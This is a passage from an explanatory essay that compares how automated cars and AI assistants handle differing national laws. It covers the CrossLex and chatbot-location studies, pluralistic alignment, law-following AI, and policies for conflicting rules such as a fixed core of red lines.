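An approval does not end automatically when a country changes its traffic law. Suppose a manufacturer had obtained type approval in July 2026 for a car whose software stored Japan's old default speed limits. When the new limit took effect on 1 September, the certificate would still have been valid, but the car would have driven at twice the new limit on many residential streets.

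Making one company responsible, as Britain and California do, gives that company a reason to prevent this. The company also needs reliable information about rule changes. Many come from local authorities, such as a lower speed limit outside one school or the closure of a street to cars, and they may take effect with little notice. Britain's 2024 Act lets ministers require traffic authorities to supply their orders in digital form, which would let a company load a new speed limit from an official source before its cars reached the sign.

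If the manufacturer has to retrain the model because one country changes its law, the car's behaviour could change in every other country the certificate covers. The authority that granted the approval would then have to decide whether, for example, a change made for Japan requires new evidence from Germany.

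## Other AI systems that serve many jurisdictions

Developers of AI assistants face a problem like that of driving companies, because one model serves people who live under different laws. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 16-year-old who buys a paid online membership. In California, the minor may be able to cancel the contract. In Germany, the contract may need the consent or later approval of the minor's legal representative, usually a parent. In China, its validity may depend on a guardian's approval. An assistant that answers questions about the purchase needs the rule for the right jurisdiction. An AI agent, which takes actions such as sending emails or buying goods, can also break that rule itself.

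Many requests to AI systems have the same answer everywhere, just as drivers everywhere follow the curve of the road. *Whose Truth?* (Janowicz, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes outputs that suit users anywhere from outputs that depend heavily on the user's location.

### Steerable pluralism and law-following AI

Steerable pluralism is the ability of one model to act on different sets of values when directed to. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines a steerably pluralistic model as one that, given a request and an attribute, produces a response that faithfully reflects that attribute, which may be a culture, a school of thought or a particular value.

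A jurisdiction-conditioned driving policy has the same structure, with the scene as *x* and the jurisdiction as *a*. Its behavior is easier to check, because a traffic code usually determines whether a turn was legal, whereas people in one country disagree about values. If a model is told to answer as "people in India" would, it may produce a stereotype, a risk that Sorensen and colleagues see in broadly defined attributes.

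They also define two other kinds of pluralism. A model with distributional pluralism gives each answer as often as a given population does. This is useful for simulating a survey but not for obeying a law. The imitation model that turned on red in 48% of cases was distributionally pluralistic. A model with Overton pluralism presents all the reasonable answers together. A car cannot do this, since it has to follow one path, but an assistant can explain the Californian, German and Chinese rules in a single reply.

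Someone still has to decide which attributes a model may adopt, and law-following AI is a partial answer. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) use the term in *Law-Following AI* for agents that serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law for them, even to complete a lawful task. They consider this most important in high-stakes settings such as government, where an agent that obeyed any order could help officials abuse their power.

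The argument for using law instead of a company's own values is that law is more legitimate. Elected legislatures pass laws, anyone can look them up, and courts settle disputes about what they mean, while no comparable institution settles disputes about ethics. But the argument is about the American legal system, and it does not cover which law an agent should follow when several countries are involved.

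O'Keefe and colleagues also leave open how strictly an agent should obey the law. They consider murder far more important to prevent than jaywalking, and doubt that an agent should avoid every action that might be unlawful. In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) add that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, including traffic laws. The dispute over Tesla's speed settings raised the same question about speed limits, and an agent's developer would have to answer it for many other laws.

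### Testing whether answers change with the country

CrossLex tests whether language models reach different legal conclusions from the same facts under the laws of China, California and Germany. Yang and colleagues chose 55 legal issues in contract, consumer, criminal, family and employment law. They wrote seven sets of facts for each issue without naming a country, which gave 385 sets and 6,149 questions. Legally trained reviewers checked the answers.

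The questions take three forms. In the simplest, the model receives the facts and one jurisdiction and must choose the right conclusion. In the joint form, it must choose one option that lists the conclusions for all three jurisdictions. In the matching form, it must assign a conclusion from a pool to each jurisdiction separately. A matching answer counts as correct in the table only if all three assignments are right.

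| Model | One jurisdiction | Joint choice | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 43.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 98.7% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 99.1% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 99.6% | 71.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.1% | 97.0% | 27.6% |

The single-jurisdiction questions are most like driving with a correct location input, and the large models did very well on them. Smaller models were less consistent across jurisdictions. Qwen3-8B answered 95% of the Chinese questions correctly but 57% of the German ones, a gap similar to the gaps between countries in GeoDrive-Bench.

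Yang and colleagues interpret the matching scores as a failure to connect each conclusion with the right legal system, but this may be only part of the explanation. GPT-5.6 matched between 47% and 51% of the conclusions correctly for each jurisdiction and got all three right on 44% of the questions, so it must have got all three wrong on at least 42%. A model that confused China with Germany would usually still be right about California, so getting all three wrong this often may come partly from trouble with the answer format.

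The researchers' selection method is another reason for doubt. They kept a question only if GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and a third model independently agreed on the answer, so it would be odd for newer models from the same companies to lack the legal knowledge for more than half of the matching questions. This filter probably also raised the single-jurisdiction scores, since it removed questions on which similar models disagreed.

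The models were much worse at citing the law than at choosing a conclusion. On the single-jurisdiction questions, GPT-5.6 had a citation F1 score of only 0.60. Giving models a search tool for legal texts helped to a limited extent, while fine-tuning small models on CrossLex improved their citations substantially. Handbook sections helped much more in GeoDrive-Bench, but the researchers had already picked the relevant section, whereas models in CrossLex relied on the search tool to find the relevant text.

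### Language as a false location signal

Users often don't say which country they are asking about. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) tested what models assume in that case. Wang and Suresh wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", in English and Chinese. Seven models from American and Chinese developers answered each prompt in both languages under three conditions, producing 2,520 answers. An annotator who could not see the models' names recorded which country's rules each answer used.

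With no added instructions, the American models used American rules in 29% of their answers to English prompts. Most of their other answers compared several countries or stayed general. When the prompts were in Chinese, the same models used China's rules in 43% of their answers and American rules in less than 1%.

In another condition, the researchers told the seven models to give only one answer. Overall, 74.5% of answers to English prompts used American rules, and 53.3% of answers to Chinese prompts used Chinese rules. The prompt's language shifted answers in the same direction in every model. A Chinese speaker living in Germany could therefore get a fluent answer about the wrong country's unemployment insurance.

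The models used language as a cue to the country, much as a driving model might use the shape of the car's bonnet. Both cues often go with a country but do not determine its law. The instruction to give one answer also made the assistants' task more like a car's, because a car always has to commit to one action. An assistant can otherwise ask where the user lives.

The test was limited because real users often give more context than a short phrase, and several of the models were small. The researchers recorded which country an answer assumed, but not whether its legal content was right. The wording of the prompts differed slightly between languages, and the companies may have added hidden instructions about location.

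Even a correct country label may not be enough when the answer depends on values. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) reports a test of AI models on child safety in China, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, with all prompts in English. The researchers scored answers against general safety rules and country-specific cultural rules. Models adapted unevenly, scoring higher for Nigeria than for India and Pakistan.

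Human judgments of safety also vary by culture. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) estimates that ignoring raters' cultural backgrounds would miss roughly 10% of content that is unsafe for a particular cultural group. Language models could not reliably imitate raters from other cultures, but fine-tuned models could identify content on which those raters disagreed. A developer could use such a model to choose which cases to send to local reviewers.

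### How assistants differ from cars

| Feature | Car | Assistant or agent |
|---|---|---|
| Whose law may apply | The place where the car is | The places where the user, the provider and the people affected are |
| Location signal | Satellite position, usually accurate to within metres | Internet address, language or the user's own statement |
| When the rule is uncertain | Must choose a path within seconds | Can often ask, or explain several countries' rules |
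| Range of law | Mainly traffic law | Almost any area of law |
| How violations come to light | Police, cameras and other drivers can see many of them | Conversations are private, and harm may appear months later |
| Repeating a test | Needs a road, recordings or a simulator | Needs text and someone qualified to grade the answers |

Normally only one country's traffic code applies to a car at any moment, even near a border. But if a person in Germany tells an American company's AI agent to send offers to customers in China, all three countries may have relevant laws. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, add that the law of the place where the servers are located could also apply. They also ask whether legislators, courts, developers or users should decide which law applies.

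Some agents therefore need more information than a single country code. The developer could give the agent a list of jurisdictions and let it act only if the action is lawful in all of them, just as a rule monitor can accept only paths that are lawful under every possible reading of a sign. This approach fails if one country on the list requires what another forbids.

The location signal is also easier to falsify. A taxi passenger in New York City cannot make the car register its location as Texas, but a user can route an internet connection through another country to get looser rules. Even a correct location may not match the country the user is asking about. If a Canadian living in Texas asked about Canadian tax, an assistant that relied on the connection would give US rules.

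Wang and Suresh recommend that assistants ask for the missing location or state which country an answer covers. Frequent questions would annoy users, so it makes sense for an assistant to ask only when the answer depends on the country. An agent should be more careful than an assistant that only gives advice, because a user can check an answer before acting on it but may not be able to undo a purchase the agent has made.

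Matched tests carry over well from driving to assistants. A tester can change "Germany" to "California" in a prompt and leave everything else the same, which is hard to do with a real street. Running 30,000 such prompts is quick, but having lawyers grade the answers is slow and expensive. Covering more of the law would add to that work, since CrossLex covers only 55 issues in three jurisdictions and an assistant may get questions about thousands of issues.

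Regulators have also been stricter about legal compliance for automated cars than for other AI systems. The UN's new rules require an automated driving system to obey traffic law, whereas Kolt and colleagues note that prominent American and EU rules on AI do not require tests of legal compliance.

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law should place duties directly on AI agents. Some participants at their workshop worried that this would draw attention away from the developers. One way to avoid this problem may be to follow Britain's rules for driverless cars, which require the car to drive legally and make a company answerable if it does not.

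### Three policies for conflicting rules

A developer can follow the local rule, follow the strictest rule everywhere, or keep a fixed core and allow local variation around it. Turning right on red is a driving example of this choice. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) provides a harder example for an assistant, in which a user in a country that prohibits the promotion of LGBTQ+ content asks about gay rights. The developer may consider this law unjust.

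Under a policy of following the local rule, a car turns right on red in Texas and waits in New York City, which is what the authorities in both places want. An AI assistant under the same policy answers a question in most countries and withholds the prohibited content where a ban applies. The legitimacy argument for obeying such a ban is much weaker if the government did not win a free election. Even in a democracy, a majority can pass a law that harms a minority.

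Following the law is also different from following a government's wishes. Albergotti reports that OpenAI is working with G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, on a version of ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates. According to a person who worked on the project, the country hopes the chatbot will take a political line consistent with the monarchy's. A policy of following local law might justify omitting content that the law bans, but it would not justify omitting content because of a political preference that is not law.

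**Following the strictest rule everywhere** means the car always waits at red, which is lawful in both places but takes some extra time. For the 16-year-old's membership, an agent working for the seller could always wait for a guardian's approval and also let the minor cancel, which should satisfy the rules described for all three jurisdictions.

The same policy works badly for the question about gay rights, because one country's ban would limit what people everywhere could read. If each of 100 countries banned a random 1% of topics, an assistant that followed every ban would refuse about 63% of all topics (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real bans overlap, so the share would be smaller, but any government could still ban a topic for the whole world. Following the strictest rule is reasonable when the extra caution is a small burden, as with headlights in poor visibility, but it does much more harm when the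 rule restricts information.

A driving model should keep a fixed core of rules and let others vary by place. The core could include avoiding collisions with people, while the rule on turning at a red light would vary. In Texas, the car would then turn at a red light only if nobody was crossing. Rulebooks for driving already use a similar order of priority.

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a comparable policy for assistants. Its "red lines" apply in every country and rule out helping with severe harms such as persecution and mass surveillance. In ChatGPT, localization may change the language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts. If the law requires OpenAI to omit something, it promises to tell the user what type of information is missing and why.

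Under this policy, the user who asked about gay rights would see a notice that the law restricts the answer. If the same government ordered OpenAI to report everyone who asked, the red line against persecution should lead the company to refuse, even if it then had to leave the country. A government that denied women driving licences, as Saudi Arabia did until 2018, could similarly demand that a car developer use driver-facing cameras to enforce that restriction. A developer with a core rule against discrimination would refuse to build that function but would still have its cars follow the country's ordinary traffic laws.

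The protection for facts is weaker than the red lines. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, forbids localization from overriding more binding principles, except where the law requires it. A law could therefore require omissions that leave the user with an unbalanced picture. With the notice, the user at least knows that something was omitted and can look for it elsewhere.

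### Whether any rules should be beyond a jurisdiction's control

The main argument for an unchangeable core is that some governments use law to harm people. A model that followed every local law would help them do so across the whole population at little expense. Kolt and colleagues themselves describe legal compliance as a minimum that other safeguards should complement.

A fixed core is also easier to engineer. It does not depend on the location signal, so a user cannot switch it off by pretending to be elsewhere. Testers can pool results across countries, so showing a violation rate below 1 in 10,000 in six countries would take about 30,000 trials without a violation in total, instead of 180,000. Testers of an assistant would still have to check that the rule holds in each language.

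The main objection is that an unelected company writes the core. O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the danger with Google's Gemini, which in early 2024 generated racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from 1943 after Google tried to make its images more varied. A national legislature can correct a bad national law, but it cannot correct a rule that a foreign company has placed outside its control, even though the company can change that rule whenever it likes.

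OpenAI writes in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society. This is a strong reason to keep the core small, but a weaker reason to have no core, because a company that helps a government persecute people has also made a moral choice.

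Even a small core needs interpretation, because people disagree about what counts as "manipulation" or "persecution", much as they disagree about "reasonable care" on the road. Publishing the core and the decisions made under it would let outsiders challenge a company's interpretation. A company can also limit the core to actions the company refuses to take. Refusing to report users to the police, for example, interferes less with a country's laws than secretly sending users banned material.

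Driving has a better source for its common rules, because governments negotiated the Vienna convention and each country chose whether to join. Assistants have no equivalent set of detailed rules, but companies can draw on human-rights agreements. Kolt and colleagues note that Anthropic based some principles in Claude's original constitution on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. This gives part of the core a source outside the company, although someone must still decide whether a ban on promoting LGBTQ+ content violates the declaration.
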